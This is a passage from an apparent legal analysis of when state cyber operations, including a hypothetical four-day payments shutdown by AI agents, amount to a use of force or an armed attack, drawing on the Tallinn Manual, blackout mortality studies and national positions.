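The best-known example is Anderson and Bell's study of the New York City blackout of 14 and 15 August 2003. They estimated about 90 excess deaths, a 28 percent increase, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that deaths from accidents rose by about 122 percent and deaths from other causes by about 25 percent. Since accidents normally cause only a small share of deaths, most of the 90 people probably died of illness. People aged 65 to 74 were the worst affected. The researchers suggested several reasons, including stopped lifts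 and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies, but a statistical comparison cannot show which of these caused a particular death or which individuals would otherwise have lived.

Later blackouts show how uncertain such figures can be. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, but their 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more, so the national figure is compatible with no increase. The evidence was stronger for people aged 65 to 84, with 94 excess deaths and an interval of 63 to 125. The multi-country study of the same blackout attributed about 160 deaths to indirect effects such as delayed emergency care, in addition to seven that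 Spain had officially confirmed. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on mortality in Tokyo, and suggests that results differ because of the timing and cause of an outage.

None of these blackouts was an attack. The clearest link between a cyber operation and a death comes from London, where in June 2024 a criminal group, Qilin, locked the systems of Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for several hospitals. The two hospital trusts worst affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Nobody has established that a state was behind the attack.

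The New York study gives a total without identifying any victim. The hospital review identifies one victim, but the attack could not be treated as the only cause. Both took far longer than a cabinet has to choose a response. Anderson and Bell published their results almost nine years after the blackout. A government that wants to count delayed deaths before it responds will mostly have to rely on forecasts.

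### Which indirect harms count

Lawyers have to decide how indirect a consequence can be and still count as harm from an operation. This is rarely a question with bombs, because the injury follows so closely from the explosion. But if AI agents disable a laboratory's computers and a patient dies while a doctor is waiting for a test result, a lawyer could count only the disabled computers or also count the death.

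In deciding whether an operation is a use of force, Australia considers its "intended or reasonably expected direct and indirect consequences", according to *Use of force*, a page of a legal toolkit hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE) in Tallinn. These include death, injury and damage to a state's objects, critical infrastructure or functioning. This test is broader than one limited to direct damage. Under this approach, the attacker is responsible for harm it should reasonably have expected, even if it did not intend that harm.

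Urs (2023), in *The Causal Question in the Application of the Law*, compares reasonable foreseeability with two other standards. One would require a "sufficiently direct and certain" link, a phrase the International Court of Justice used when it considered compensation in Bosnia's genocide case. Applied to force, this standard would usually count only harm to the computers and exclude harm to the patient. The other would require the harm to be proximate, meaning close enough in time and space, but states would have little idea in advance of where the line falls. Urs prefers reasonable foreseeability, which would cover serious indirect harm and can be applied before a state launches an operation. Australia and New Zealand, the only states Urs found that had addressed causation in relation to the ban on force, both support it. The United States, however, refers to operations that "proximately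 result" in death, injury or significant destruction, which may point to a narrower test.

Pobjie favours that narrower approach, holding that physical harm has to follow from the act without intermediate steps. This would exclude operations that affect financial markets or the electricity grid. Pobjie accepts that cutting the power to a hospital can injure people, but considers the injury too far removed from the power cut.

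Foreseeability is a better test than strict directness, provided that the adviser asks how likely the deaths were and not merely whether anyone could have imagined them. Requiring directness does guard against a test so generous that it could turn many disruptions into uses of force after the fact, since almost any long outage in a country of 50 million people will contribute to somebody's death. But a strict requirement lets a state cut off a hospital's power, knowing that patients depend on it, and then point to the number of steps between the power cut and the deaths. Although the blackout studies cannot identify victims, a government with access to them will find it hard to maintain that it expected no deaths from a long power cut to a large city.

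Missed wages and lost sales are plainly foreseeable results of the payments shutdown. Deaths are less foreseeable, because people can often borrow, use cash or get essential medicine on credit for four days. Deaths would be easier to foresee if the shutdown lasted for weeks or the attacker had also disabled cash machines.

### Rules 68 and 69 of the Tallinn Manual

The 2017 edition of the Tallinn Manual covers the ban on force in two rules. Rule 68 restates Article 2(4) for cyber operations, which are unlawful if they amount to a threat or use of force. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation counts as a use of force if a non-cyber operation of similar scale and effects would count as one. Both rules come from the 2013 edition, as Rules 10 and 11.

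The comparison works well when code causes the kind of harm that a weapon would. The United States gives as examples operations that trigger a nuclear meltdown, open a dam above a populated area or make aircraft crash by disabling air traffic control. Israel's example is a hack of a railway network meant to make trains collide. In each case the adviser can ask how the law would treat the same harm if explosives had caused it.

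Comparing the attack with a physical operation works less well for lost services, because the answer depends on which physical operation the adviser chooses. A missile that destroyed a payments company's data centre would be a use of force, and it might stop card payments for four days. But it would still be a use of force if a backup site took over at once and no payment failed, because the missile destroyed a building. The comparison therefore does not show whether the loss of payments alone would amount to a use of force.

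Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, writes that the Tallinn experts all accepted physical damage or injury as sufficient for a use of force. They also agreed, by analogy with *Nicaragua*, that giving a rebel group malware and training it to use the malware in forceful operations is a use of force, while only funding the group is not. They could not agree on a clear line for other cases and instead offered a list of factors that states might consider.

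Most of the list comes from an article Schmitt published in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law* in 1999. The Charter separates armed force from economic and political pressure by the instrument a state uses, which is a poor guide when the instrument is a computer, so Schmitt asked what usually distinguishes the consequences of armed force. They tend to be more severe, to come sooner and more directly, to involve crossing into the target's territory, and to be easier to measure. States also generally presume that violence is unlawful and that economic pressure is lawful. The Tallinn experts later added military character and state involvement.

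The table lists the eight factors. The questions in the middle column follow the first edition, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013).

| Factor | What the adviser asks | The payments shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How many people died, and how much damage was there over how large an area? | No deaths or broken equipment, but a national service stopped for four days |
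| Immediacy | How soon did the effects begin, and how quickly did they fade? | Payments failed at once and resumed after four days |
| Directness | Did the operation cause the effects, or did other causes contribute? | The operation stopped payments directly; lost sales and missed wages came a step later |
| Invasiveness | Did the operation break into a secure network inside the target country? | The agents entered a protected national network |
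| Measurability | Can anyone quantify the effects and separate them from those of other events? | Failed payments are easy to count; the final economic loss is not |
| Military character | Did armed forces carry out the operation, or were they the target? | The target was civilian; the attacker may have been a military unit |
| State involvement | How closely was a state involved? | Very closely if a state organ ran the agents |
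| Presumptive legality | Have states generally treated this kind of act as force, or does it resemble something lawful? | It resembles economic pressure in its effects but not in its method |

The experts did not regard the list as complete. They thought states might also consider the political climate, the attacker's identity and record, whether the operation appeared to prepare the way for military force, and whether the target was critical infrastructure.

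Only severity can be decisive on its own. Under the Manual, physical harm to people or property is enough to make an operation a use of force, unless the harm is trivial, while mere inconvenience is never enough. The remaining factors describe how the harm came about or who caused it, and an operation can score highly on nearly all of them without doing any harm. For example, military hackers who copy files from a foreign defence ministry act for a state, against a military target, deep inside a secure network, but their operation is still espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit.

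When an operation's effects fall between inconvenience and physical harm, the experts intended lawyers to weigh the factors together. An intrusive operation that knocks a website offline for a while is unlikely to count as force. Some states think a massive operation that cripples an economy might, even though economic coercion is presumptively lawful. The Manual assigns no weights to the factors, so two competent advisers could use the table and reach different conclusions about the payments shutdown. An adviser who considered it force would rely mainly on the scale of the disruption and the intrusion into a national network, while one who disagreed would rely mainly on the absence of physical harm and the quick recovery.

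### Which states use such factors

Several governments have adopted this method, although they rarely copy the Tallinn list exactly. France, one of the earliest, said in 2019 that an operation without physical effects may be a use of force, depending on the circumstances, who was behind it and whether they were military, how far they intruded, what effects they caused or intended, and what they targeted. It added that financing or training people to carry out cyberattacks against France could also be a use of force, which goes beyond *Nicaragua* by including financing.

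The Norwegian Government's *Norwegian Positions on Selected Questions of International Law Relating to Cyberspace* (2021) follows the Tallinn list closely and adds the nature of the target. *Denmark's Position Paper on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Kjelgaard and Melgaard, 2023) repeats all eight factors, but calls them only "useful reference points" and acknowledges that few states have publicly endorsed these particular ones. Germany names severity, immediacy, the degree of intrusion, and how well organised and coordinated the operation was. The United States looks at the context, the attacker and its intent, the target and its location, and the effects.

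Schmitt and Pakkam also count Sweden in this group, but the passage they quote as Swedish comes from Singapore, as their footnote and CCDCOE's *National position of Singapore (2021)* show. The Government Offices of Sweden's *Position Paper on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2022) lists no factors. Sweden compares an operation's scale and effects with those of physical force, case by case, and expects most cyber operations to fall short.

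France, Singapore and the United States include the attacker's intent in their lists of factors, but it is not one of the eight Tallinn factors. If AI agents stopped a payments network when their operator had wanted them only to copy data, the American approach would give some weight to the operator's purpose, whereas an adviser who kept to the eight factors would look mainly at what happened. No state treats its list as exhaustive, so these differences need not become competing tests, but governments have not agreed on a common method.

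### Economic harm as force

The traditional view is that economic pressure is not force. In 1945 the drafters of the Charter rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures. The Charter's preamble also refers to "armed force". The 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations dealt with economic coercion under the separate rule against intervention in another state's affairs. The judges in *Nicaragua* did not find that the American trade embargo and aid cuts broke even that rule. A 2011 Dutch government advisory report likewise observed that suspending trade or freezing assets can badly hurt a country without being force.

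The traditional view that economic loss alone is not a use of force has a practical purpose. Governments often damage each other's economies through tariffs, embargoes and sanctions. If economic loss were enough, severe sanctions could count as a use of force, and states would lose one of their main alternatives to violence.

Three governments have nevertheless allowed that economic harm could make a cyber operation a use of force. The Netherlands quotes its advisers' 2011 view but concludes that "at this time it cannot be ruled out" that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact may be a use of force. Kjelgaard and Melgaard use similar language in setting out Denmark's position, and give the example of an operation that causes significant economic damage by making a state's financial system malfunction. Norway says more definitely that a state may breach Article 2(4)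 by digitally sabotaging another state's banks and financial system, or through other operations with widespread and destabilising economic effects.

These statements are important because they come from states, but none of the three governments commits itself to treating economic harm as force in any particular case, or gives a figure or a minimum duration. Italy, writing more generally, says that including loss of function in the ban on force is controversial, though it can see a justification in modern societies' dependence on computers.

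A difference in method can largely reconcile the new statements with the traditional view. A state imposes sanctions by withholding its own trade or freezing assets within its reach, but it shuts down a foreign payments network by breaking into another country's systems. The Tallinn factors of invasiveness and presumptive legality reflect this difference. It explains Denmark's statement less well, because Denmark says that economic or political coercion in general might fall within Article 2(4) and mentions a cyber operation only as an example.

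The payments case may also fall into a different legal category, unlawful intervention. Norway gives the example of an operation that temporarily shuts down power, broadcasting or telecommunications to compel a government to do something. A four-day payments shutdown meant to extract a policy concession would fit that description well. It would be closer to Norway's examples of force if it also destabilised the wider economy. The two categories can overlap, because a state may use force to coerce.

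### The objection that the factors are not law

Critics can fairly object that the Tallinn factors predict how states will react, not what the law requires. The Tallinn experts described them as influences on states' assessments, not formal legal criteria. The Netherlands endorses the approach but says explicitly that the factors are not binding. A state's reaction may not show what Article 2(4) means, because a government may denounce an operation because of who carried it out, or keep quiet because it conducts similar operations itself.

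Some of the factors also fit poorly with a test based on effects. An operation that stops a payments network has more military character if an army's cyber command carries it out than if a civilian intelligence agency does, but shoppers and employers suffer the same harm. State involvement raises a similar difficulty, because once an operation is legally a state's own act, it is not obvious why closer involvement should make it more forceful.

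Predictions about states carry more weight in international law than in a domestic system because states' own positions help make the law. When France or Norway adopts a set of factors, the list becomes that state's position as well as an expert's forecast. Schmitt and Pakkam report that no state has rejected looking at several factors.

This reply defends the method persuasively, but it does not make the result settled law. The positions mostly concern hypothetical cases. Brazil pointed out in 2021 that no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyberattack had violated the ban on force, and for that reason it urged caution in comparing cyberattacks with physical attacks. An adviser can use the factors to organise the argument and anticipate how allies will respond, but it would be a mistake to add them up and present the total to the cabinet as a legal finding.

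### Two ways to get the answer wrong

One error is to count only physical damage. The US Defense Department came close to this test in 2020, when it said its lawyers consider whether an operation causes injury or damage that would be a use of force if a missile or a mine had caused it. If the adviser applied that question only to equipment, they would conclude that AI agents could switch off a northern country's electricity for three weeks in January without using force, as long as every transformer survived. The adviser would have overlooked the foreseeable deaths from cold and the positions of France, Norway and the Netherlands, which all accept that non-physical effects may be enough.

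The opposite error is to treat every outage as a use of force. Germany considers that the vast majority of malicious cyber operations do not qualify. A government that treated them all as force would accuse other states of breaking one of the Charter's central rules whenever a ministry's website went down, and would have to accept the same description of its own operations. The error would be more dangerous for a government that shared the American view that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence, because it could lead directly to a claim that the government may use force in return.

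An operation that does not amount to a use of force may still be unlawful. Sweden considers that loss of functionality can violate a state's sovereignty, and Norway and Denmark take a similar view. The adviser therefore does not need to stretch the meaning of force to say that the foreign government broke the law.

On the facts so far, the adviser could tell the cabinet that the payments shutdown was probably unlawful and arguably a use of force. Norway's position is the best support for calling it a use of force. That argument would be much stronger if the shutdown had lasted a month, if banks had permanently lost their records, or if the attacker had good reason to expect people to die.

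## Deciding whether it is grave enough to be an armed attack

In most states' view, the cabinet may use force in return only if the adviser can show that the payments shutdown was among the gravest uses of force, not just arguably a use of force. The United States recognises no gap between a use of force and an armed attack, so it would regard the matter as largely decided once it had found a use of force. Other governments have to assess gravity, and the International Court of Justice has given them only the phrase "scale and effects" as a guide.

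Schmitt and Pakkam found that governments tend to use the same method to identify a use of force and an armed attack. They look at an operation's consequences, often with a list of factors like the Tallinn Manual's, but require more serious consequences for an armed attack. NATO's 2020 doctrine on cyber operations applies a single list to both questions, including interference with critical infrastructure and how severe and reversible the effects are. How much more serious the consequences must be is a matter of judgement, and Finland considers it impossible to set a precise quantitative threshold.

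### What the Tallinn experts agreed on

Rule 71 of the 2017 Tallinn Manual allows a state to defend itself against a cyber operation that rises to the level of an armed attack. Whether an operation does so "depends on its scale and effects". This test adds little to *Nicaragua*. The commentary is more useful to an adviser because it records how the experts would apply the rule.

The experts all agreed that a cyber operation alone could be an armed attack. They reasoned from chemical, biological and radiological weapons. These do not work by blast or impact, but everyone accepts that a large enough attack with them gives rise to a right of self-defence, because it may cause serious suffering or death. The experts disagreed about whether "armed" requires a weapon. Most thought it did not, and asked instead whether the effects resembled those of a conventional armed attack.

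They also agreed on the clearest cases. CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, which closely follows the 2017 commentary, lists cyber operations that "seriously injure or kill a number of persons" or that significantly damage or destroy property. Under the 2013 edition's lower standard, any use of force that injured someone or damaged property was grave enough. An operation that burned out one transformer and hurt nobody would meet the 2013 standard but might not meet the later one. Schmitt and Pakkam write that the second group of experts made no substantive change to the first group's work on force, so the new wording was probably meant as a clarification. The first group had already acknowledged that the exact minimum level of harm was unclear.

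An operation can be an armed attack without killing anyone, because damage to property can be enough. If AI agents wrecked the generators at a country's main power stations without hurting the staff, all the Tallinn experts would have accepted that the country could defend itself. Operations that cause no physical damage are harder to classify.

The experts also all agreed that some operations do not qualify as armed attacks, such as espionage, data theft, and brief or periodic interruptions of non-essential services. Nearly all the AI-driven operations that investigators have confirmed so far belong in this group, since they mainly involved data theft. The payments shutdown is harder to classify, because payments are an essential service and four days is more than a brief interruption.

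### The stock exchange example

The experts disagreed about whether an operation that injures nobody and damages nothing, but has other extensive harmful effects, can be an armed attack. Their example was a cyber operation against the New York Stock Exchange that makes the market crash. Some would not call this an armed attack because they were not convinced that financial loss alone was the relevant kind of damage. Others thought the extent of the harm mattered more than its nature, and considered such a crash catastrophic enough to qualify. On their approach, disabling major parts of a country's critical infrastructure could also be an armed attack if the effects were severe, even if nothing was destroyed.

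The wording of the commentary gives some idea of how evenly the experts were divided. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 article about the second edition by Jensen, a member of both groups, explains that the experts had to agree unanimously on each rule but could record disagreements in the commentary. The commentary normally mentions a majority if there was one. "Some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" means one or two. On the stock exchange, the commentary gives the views of "some" and "others" without identifying a majority, so an adviser cannot claim that most of the experts supported either side.

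The split also comes from a fairly narrow group. Jensen describes the first set of experts as specialists in the law of armed conflict, mainly from Western countries. After criticism, the organisers recruited more widely for the second edition, bringing in members from China, Thailand, Japan and Belarus, but that edition took most of its material on force from the first. More than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, commented on drafts of the second edition, but the final text was the experts' own. According to the introduction to *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, they acted solely in a personal capacity and the book is not an official document.

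The Manual shows that competent lawyers can disagree in good faith about the payments case. To find out whether the law has moved towards either side, the adviser has to look at what governments have said.

### What governments have said

The table compares twelve positions, starting with those that most clearly accept that an armed attack need not cause deaths or physical damage. Most of the quotations come from Schmitt and Pakkam. Others come from Graham (2024), in *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*, a restatement of the law on the use of force by an international group of experts.

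| Government or body | Year | On what makes an armed attack | Could lost services or money be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2021 | Gives the example of a "sustained and long-term outage of Singapore's critical infrastructure" | Yes, "in certain limited circumstances" |
| France | 2019 | Includes "considerable physical or economic damage" | Yes, unless the effects are limited or reversible |
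| Ireland | 2023 | Includes disabled computer infrastructure with "comparable impacts to those of a conventional armed assault" | Yes for lost services, on a significant scale |
| Norway | 2021 | Includes an operation that "severely damages or disables a State's critical infrastructure or functions" | Possibly; Norway says it "may" |
| Italy | 2021 | Includes "disruption in critical infrastructure functioning" | Apparently for lost services, though Italy calls their status even as force controversial |
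| Iran | 2020 | Cites operations against critical infrastructure as potential armed attacks | Probably for lost services, as Schmitt and Pakkam read it |
| Australia | 2021 | Requires "damage equivalent to a traditional armed attack" | Probably for lost services, as Schmitt and Pakkam read it |
| Germany | 2021 | Requires effects "comparable to traditional kinetic armed attack" | Unclear; names destruction, injury, death and serious territorial incursions |
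| African Union | 2024 | Considers duration, targets and "the extent of the damage caused" | Unclear |
| Netherlands | 2019 | Sees "no international consensus" if there are no deaths or physical damage | Left open |
| Finland | 2020 | Expects "death, injury or substantial material damage" | Left open for economic collapse |
| Cuba | 2017 | Objects to invoking self-defence over cyber operations | No, on the logic of its objection |

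Singapore has gone furthest on lost services, saying expressly that an operation might be an armed attack even if it causes no death, injury, physical damage or destruction. Its example involves only an outage, but the outage must be sustained and long-term, and must affect critical infrastructure. A four-day failure of card payments would probably not meet those conditions.

According to Schmitt and Pakkam, France is the only state to have said unambiguously that economic damage alone can be enough for an armed attack. The French text supports that reading, since it lists loss of life, physical damage and economic damage as alternatives. But the example that follows is much more severe. It describes a failure of critical infrastructure with significant consequences, or with consequences liable to "paralyse whole swathes of the country's activity", cause technological or ecological disasters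 and "claim numerous victims". France then compares the effects to those of conventional weapons. France could therefore cite its own example to refuse an ally that asked for help after a financial crash that killed no one, even though the list of alternatives would support the ally's request.

Norway's position raises a different problem for the payments case. As the previous section described, Norway accepts that sabotage of a state's banks and financial system may be a use of force. For armed attacks, it refers to disabling critical infrastructure or state functions, and the example Schmitt and Pakkam quote is an operation that brings down an aircraft. To rely on Norway, the adviser would have to argue that the payments network is critical infrastructure. That argument is reasonable, and Graham lists banking and finance as vital infrastructure alongside power, water, transport and the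 main hospitals. But it combines statements Norway made about two different thresholds, use of force and armed attack.

Finland says it is obvious that an attack must have caused death, injury or substantial material damage to count as an armed attack, which sounds like the narrow view. But it also says that the collapse of a state's financial system, or of parts of its economy, "merits further consideration" as a possible armed attack. Most likely, Finland thinks the current rule requires physical harm but could be extended to cover economic collapse.

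Cuba objects to applying the right of self-defence to cyber operations at all. At the last session of a UN expert group in June 2017, its representative, Miguel Rodriguez, warned against a reinterpretation of the Charter that would impose the "Law of the Jungle", in which the most powerful states always prevail over the most vulnerable. Schmitt and Pakkam reply that nobody can now seriously claim that self-defence is unavailable against cyber operations. They note that the 2021 UN expert report mentions an "inherent right" of states, and that the word "inherent" appears only once in the Charter, in Article 51. This answers the claim that self-defence never applies, but not Cuba's worry that strong states will decide for themselves when an outage is grave enough. That worry is greatest where the threshold is vague.

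### Not ruling something out is different from accepting it

Schmitt and Pakkam reported in 2024 that no state had ruled out treating an operation with grave enough economic consequences as an armed attack. The finding is useful but easy to overstate, because a government that has published nothing, or that says the question needs more study, has not ruled anything out. A minister could truthfully tell parliament that no state had rejected the country's claim of self-defence even if most states had expressed no view.

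There is much less positive support. Schmitt and Pakkam list ten governments that count a loss of function as a kind of damage when they assess an armed attack: Australia, Canada, Estonia, France, Germany, Iran, Ireland, Italy, Singapore and Switzerland. Even this list overstates Germany's support. The German statement on armed attacks that Graham quotes names physical destruction, injury, death and serious territorial incursions as relevant factors. It includes indirect deaths, but this does not help a victim state if nobody has died.

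Graham, more cautiously, finds "some State support" for treating operations that severely impede vital infrastructure as armed attacks even without casualties or physical damage, and cites France, Norway, Singapore and Costa Rica. However, Costa Rica's example is an operation that causes significant loss of life and destroys critical infrastructure, so it is weak evidence about outages that kill no one. The French example also includes victims. Norway and Singapore therefore provide the strongest support of the four. Graham concludes that states are divided, and that the wider view may have merit as a proposal for what the law should become, especially in extreme cases.

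The 2024 survey also draws on one author's conversations with officials in many countries, and reports that other states share France's concern about being able to respond with force to a devastating attack on the economy. These conversations suggest that the published positions understate support for a wider rule. But states develop the law through their actions and public statements, and a government can abandon a view it holds only in private without explanation. Officials may also have good reasons to keep quiet, since a wide rule would apply to their own country's operations.

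The Netherlands said in 2019 that there was no consensus for calling an operation an armed attack if it kills nobody and causes no physical damage, however serious its other consequences. That is still a fair description of the law, but several governments have since said publicly that they would consider calling such an operation an armed attack.

### Positions issued since 2025 and the next Tallinn Manual

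CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published their views on cyber law before the last session of a UN working group on cyber security in July 2025. Thailand affirmed that the UN Charter applies to states' conduct in cyberspace. New Zealand's changes to its 2020 statement concerned collective countermeasures, the duty to prevent harm from one's own territory, and the law of armed conflict, according to MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025). The 2020 statement gave the example of an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life, which would be an armed attack on any view.

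Among NATO members, Belgium published a position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia has indicated that it will revise its own, according to an analysis reported by ComplexDiscovery. Ten allies rely solely on the European Union's common position, and Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey have none. This matters for collective defence because every ally has a say in whether NATO treats an operation as an armed attack, including those that have never explained where they think the threshold lies.

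The UN talks did not produce a clearer rule. An August 2026 opinion article in The National, an Emirati newspaper, reports that after some states objected, negotiators removed a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force. The working group's final report reaffirmed the existing rules, and a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has taken over the group's work. If states could not agree on a sentence about force, they are unlikely to agree soon on the higher threshold of armed attack.

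China and Russia have given advisers very little guidance. Both belonged to the UN expert groups that accepted that the Charter applies to cyber operations, but Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) finds that they accept international law only in general terms and avoid explaining how it works in cyber warfare. The article deals mainly with the law that applies once a war has begun, where it finds many other states similarly reluctant to be specific. It interprets the silence as a sign that states disagree and do not want to restrict operations they consider valuable. Two permanent members of the Security Council have therefore not committed themselves to either reading of "armed attack" in the payments case, and could choose one when a real case arose.

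NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn is sponsoring a third edition of the Manual, with Schmitt again as director. It has invited experts around the world to suggest changes to the rules and commentary based on state practice. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) says in a workshop report that the project will also approach states to clarify the commentary. The new edition could replace the stock exchange disagreement with a fuller account of what governments believe. It could not settle the disagreement by itself because, as the ministry notes, it will be academic work, not law.

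### Two scholarly tests for bloodless attacks

Schmitt and Pakkam quote a 2024 textbook on the use of force in which Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó propose that an operation that does no immediate physical harm "could indeed" be an armed attack if it meets three conditions. It must prevent the target state from performing essential functions for a prolonged period, or be clearly aimed at doing so. Its effects must be impossible, or at least not easy, to reverse. And it must be attributable to a state or an organised armed group.

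Gill and Tibori-Szabó's test measures gravity mostly through its conditions about duration and reversal. It would exclude a month-long outage of a ministry's website, because the state could still govern, and a nationwide power cut that engineers fixed in an afternoon. A harder case is an operation that scrambles the records of a country's land registry, tax office and pension system. Electricity and shops would keep working, but the state could not prove who owned property or pay its pensioners, perhaps for months. The test could cover this operation, although someone looking only for outages might miss it.

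Their test has two weak points. Because it includes operations "clearly aimed at" stopping essential functions, a state might claim to have suffered an armed attack even if its defences had worked. The law treats missiles similarly, and Graham notes that one that misses and falls harmlessly into the sea may still be an armed attack. But investigators can usually work out what a missile was meant to hit, whereas they may find it hard to tell whether AI agents found inside a network were meant to disrupt it or only to spy. Whether the condition about reversal is met also depends partly on how well the victim prepared. If two countries suffer the same attack and only one kept backups, the test could allow the less careful country to use force but not the other.

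Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, doubted in the 2017 edition of his book on self-defence that purely financial losses would by themselves qualify as an armed attack. He thought the case would be clearer if the victim state's whole economic infrastructure were to "verge on collapse".

Under Dinstein's approach, the size of the victim's economy matters. Suppose an attack destroys $5 billion of output. In a country that produces $20 billion a year, that is a quarter of annual output, and losing it could threaten the state's ability to function. In a country that produces $2 trillion, it is a quarter of one percent. Measuring the loss against the economy seems fairer to small states than any fixed sum, but identical operations against two neighbours could then have different legal results. The standard is high in either country, since economies often suffer deep recessions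 without nearing collapse.

The payments shutdown fails both tests. It stopped a vital service for four days, which is not a prolonged period, and the service recovered. Shops lost sales and employers missed a payday, but the economy did not approach collapse. To make a serious argument under Gill and Tibori-Szabó's test, the adviser would need evidence that the disruption had lasted for weeks or that the banks could not reconstruct their records. Dinstein's test would require evidence that the damage had spread well beyond payments, for instance that banks were failing and imports had stopped.

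### The case for a narrow reading

Those who would count only physical harm as an armed attack worry mainly about pretexts for war. Schmitt and Pakkam find it well settled that a state may answer a cyber armed attack with missiles if that is necessary and proportionate. If a bank outage could be an armed attack, the state claiming self-defense might cause the first deaths in the conflict, and it could also ask its allies to join in.

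Physical harm is also easier for outsiders to verify than economic damage. Journalists can photograph a ruined power station, and hospitals can count the injured. Measuring economic damage requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, and the victim's government usually holds most of the data. A government that wanted a war could exaggerate its losses, and other states would struggle to disprove the claim in time.

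The article in The National likewise argues that only death, injury or physical destruction on the scale of a conventional attack could justify a military response, and that financial damage does not, "however costly". In its view, a strict reading of the Charter offers the best protection against powerful states. But the article also ranks the 2015 cyberattacks that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine among the gravest operations, alongside Stuxnet. Those attacks chiefly caused a loss of function, and the power cut ended within hours. If that was an armed attack, physical destruction cannot be the test. The example illustrates how hard it is to keep to the narrow reading when an attack cuts off electricity in winter rather than causing financial loss.

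The Charter's wording also supports the narrow reading. "Armed attack" is a more restrictive term than "force", and in 1945 states did not regard economic measures even as force. It would be odd if economic harm now counted as an armed attack when most governments have not accepted that it counts as force.

### The case for a broad reading

Supporters of a broader reading point out that the 1945 wording rests on the assumption that a state could stop another country's essential services only by physically attacking them. In a 2019 speech that Schmitt and Pakkam quote, Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that it can take less to cause serious harm as a country moves more of its life online. A country that has closed most of its bank branches and rarely uses cash suffers more from a payments failure than it would have forty years ago. If the right of self-defence is meant to let a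 state protect its existence and basic functions, it is hard to see why it should depend on whether the attacker broke a machine or merely stopped it from working.

A strict physical test can also rank operations in the wrong order. Suppose one attacker destroys the transformers at three rural substations, and 2,000 people lose power for a day. Another leaves every transformer intact but keeps 30 million people without power for a month. If only physical damage counted, the first operation would be more likely to qualify as an armed attack, although hardly anyone would consider it the graver of the two. In practice, the second would probably cause deaths, so many lawyers could reach the right result without changing the test. But the victim might have to either wait for evidence of those deaths before defending itself or base its case on a forecast.

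The law already recognises some armed attacks that do no physical harm. Graham cites the German invasion of Denmark in 1940 and Russia's invasion of Crimea in 2014 as examples of invasions that are armed attacks even if nobody resists them, and treats a blockade the same way. Supporters of the broad reading can argue that depriving a state of control over its territory is grave in itself, and that depriving it of control over its power grid may be equally grave. The comparison is imperfect because Graham places these cases under "invasion or hostile intrusion" and describes such intrusions as occurring on land, by sea or in the air. Elsewhere, however, Graham accepts that an armed attack can take place through computers.

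Supporters can also answer the fear of pretexts, because force must still be necessary and proportionate even after an armed attack. If the grid has already been repaired and no further attack is coming, force is hard to justify under any interpretation of the law. These limits restrain a government that takes the law seriously, but they give less protection against one looking for an excuse, because that government will also be the first to judge whether force was necessary.

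The narrow reading is the better account of the law today, since every state that accepts self-defence against cyber operations would allow it in response to grave physical harm, and only a few have clearly gone further. But supporters of the broad reading are right that the narrow one has a weakness, which is clearest when electricity, water or hospital systems fail for a long time. The broad reading is less persuasive for financial losses, because people can live for some time with less money and governments can compensate them afterwards, whereas nobody can compensate a person who has frozen to death.

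### A working rule

An adviser who must decide before the law is settled can apply both readings. An operation that qualifies as an armed attack on the narrow reading is clearly above the threshold, and one that fails even on the broad reading is clearly below it. Operations that qualify only on the broad reading are contested.

The clearly-above group consists of operations that kill or seriously injure a number of people, or cause significant physical destruction, directly or as a reasonably foreseeable result. Examples include opening a dam above a town, or wrecking a country's main generators even if nobody is hurt. The adviser should check that the harm was deliberate, because lawyers disagree about whether accidents count. Most of the Tallinn experts thought intention was irrelevant, whereas Graham excludes accidental and negligent harm.

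An operation without such harm should be treated as contested only if it stopped an essential national service for weeks, did lasting damage to records or systems that the state cannot function without, or brought the economy close to collapse. The figure of weeks is a judgement based on Singapore's "long-term" outage and Gill and Tibori-Szabó's "prolonged period", neither of which gives a number. A month-long national blackout in mild weather with all the equipment intact would be contested. The same blackout in a northern January would be much closer to a clear armed attack, because the attacker should have expected many people to die, though a lawyer who counts only direct physical harm would disagree.

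Anything less serious clearly falls below the threshold of armed attack, including data theft, a government website that is offline for a week, and a regional power failure that ends the same day. The power-grid case in CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* involves significant inconvenience to many households and some economic damage, but no sign of physical damage. It would also fall below the threshold unless the outage were prolonged.

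The rule treats each operation separately. Several states would also add related operations together, so a series of small incidents could reach a higher category.

If states would disagree about whether an operation is an armed attack, the adviser should not tell the cabinet that it has a right to use force. The adviser should say that some states would probably accept a claim of self-defence, but that others would regard the response as a violation of Article 2(4), and a court might agree with the states that object. On the facts so far, the payments shutdown is not grave enough even to be a contested case. It lasted only days, the network recovered, and the economy was never near collapse, so the adviser should tell the cabinet that it has no right to respond with force.

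## Counting many small operations as one attack

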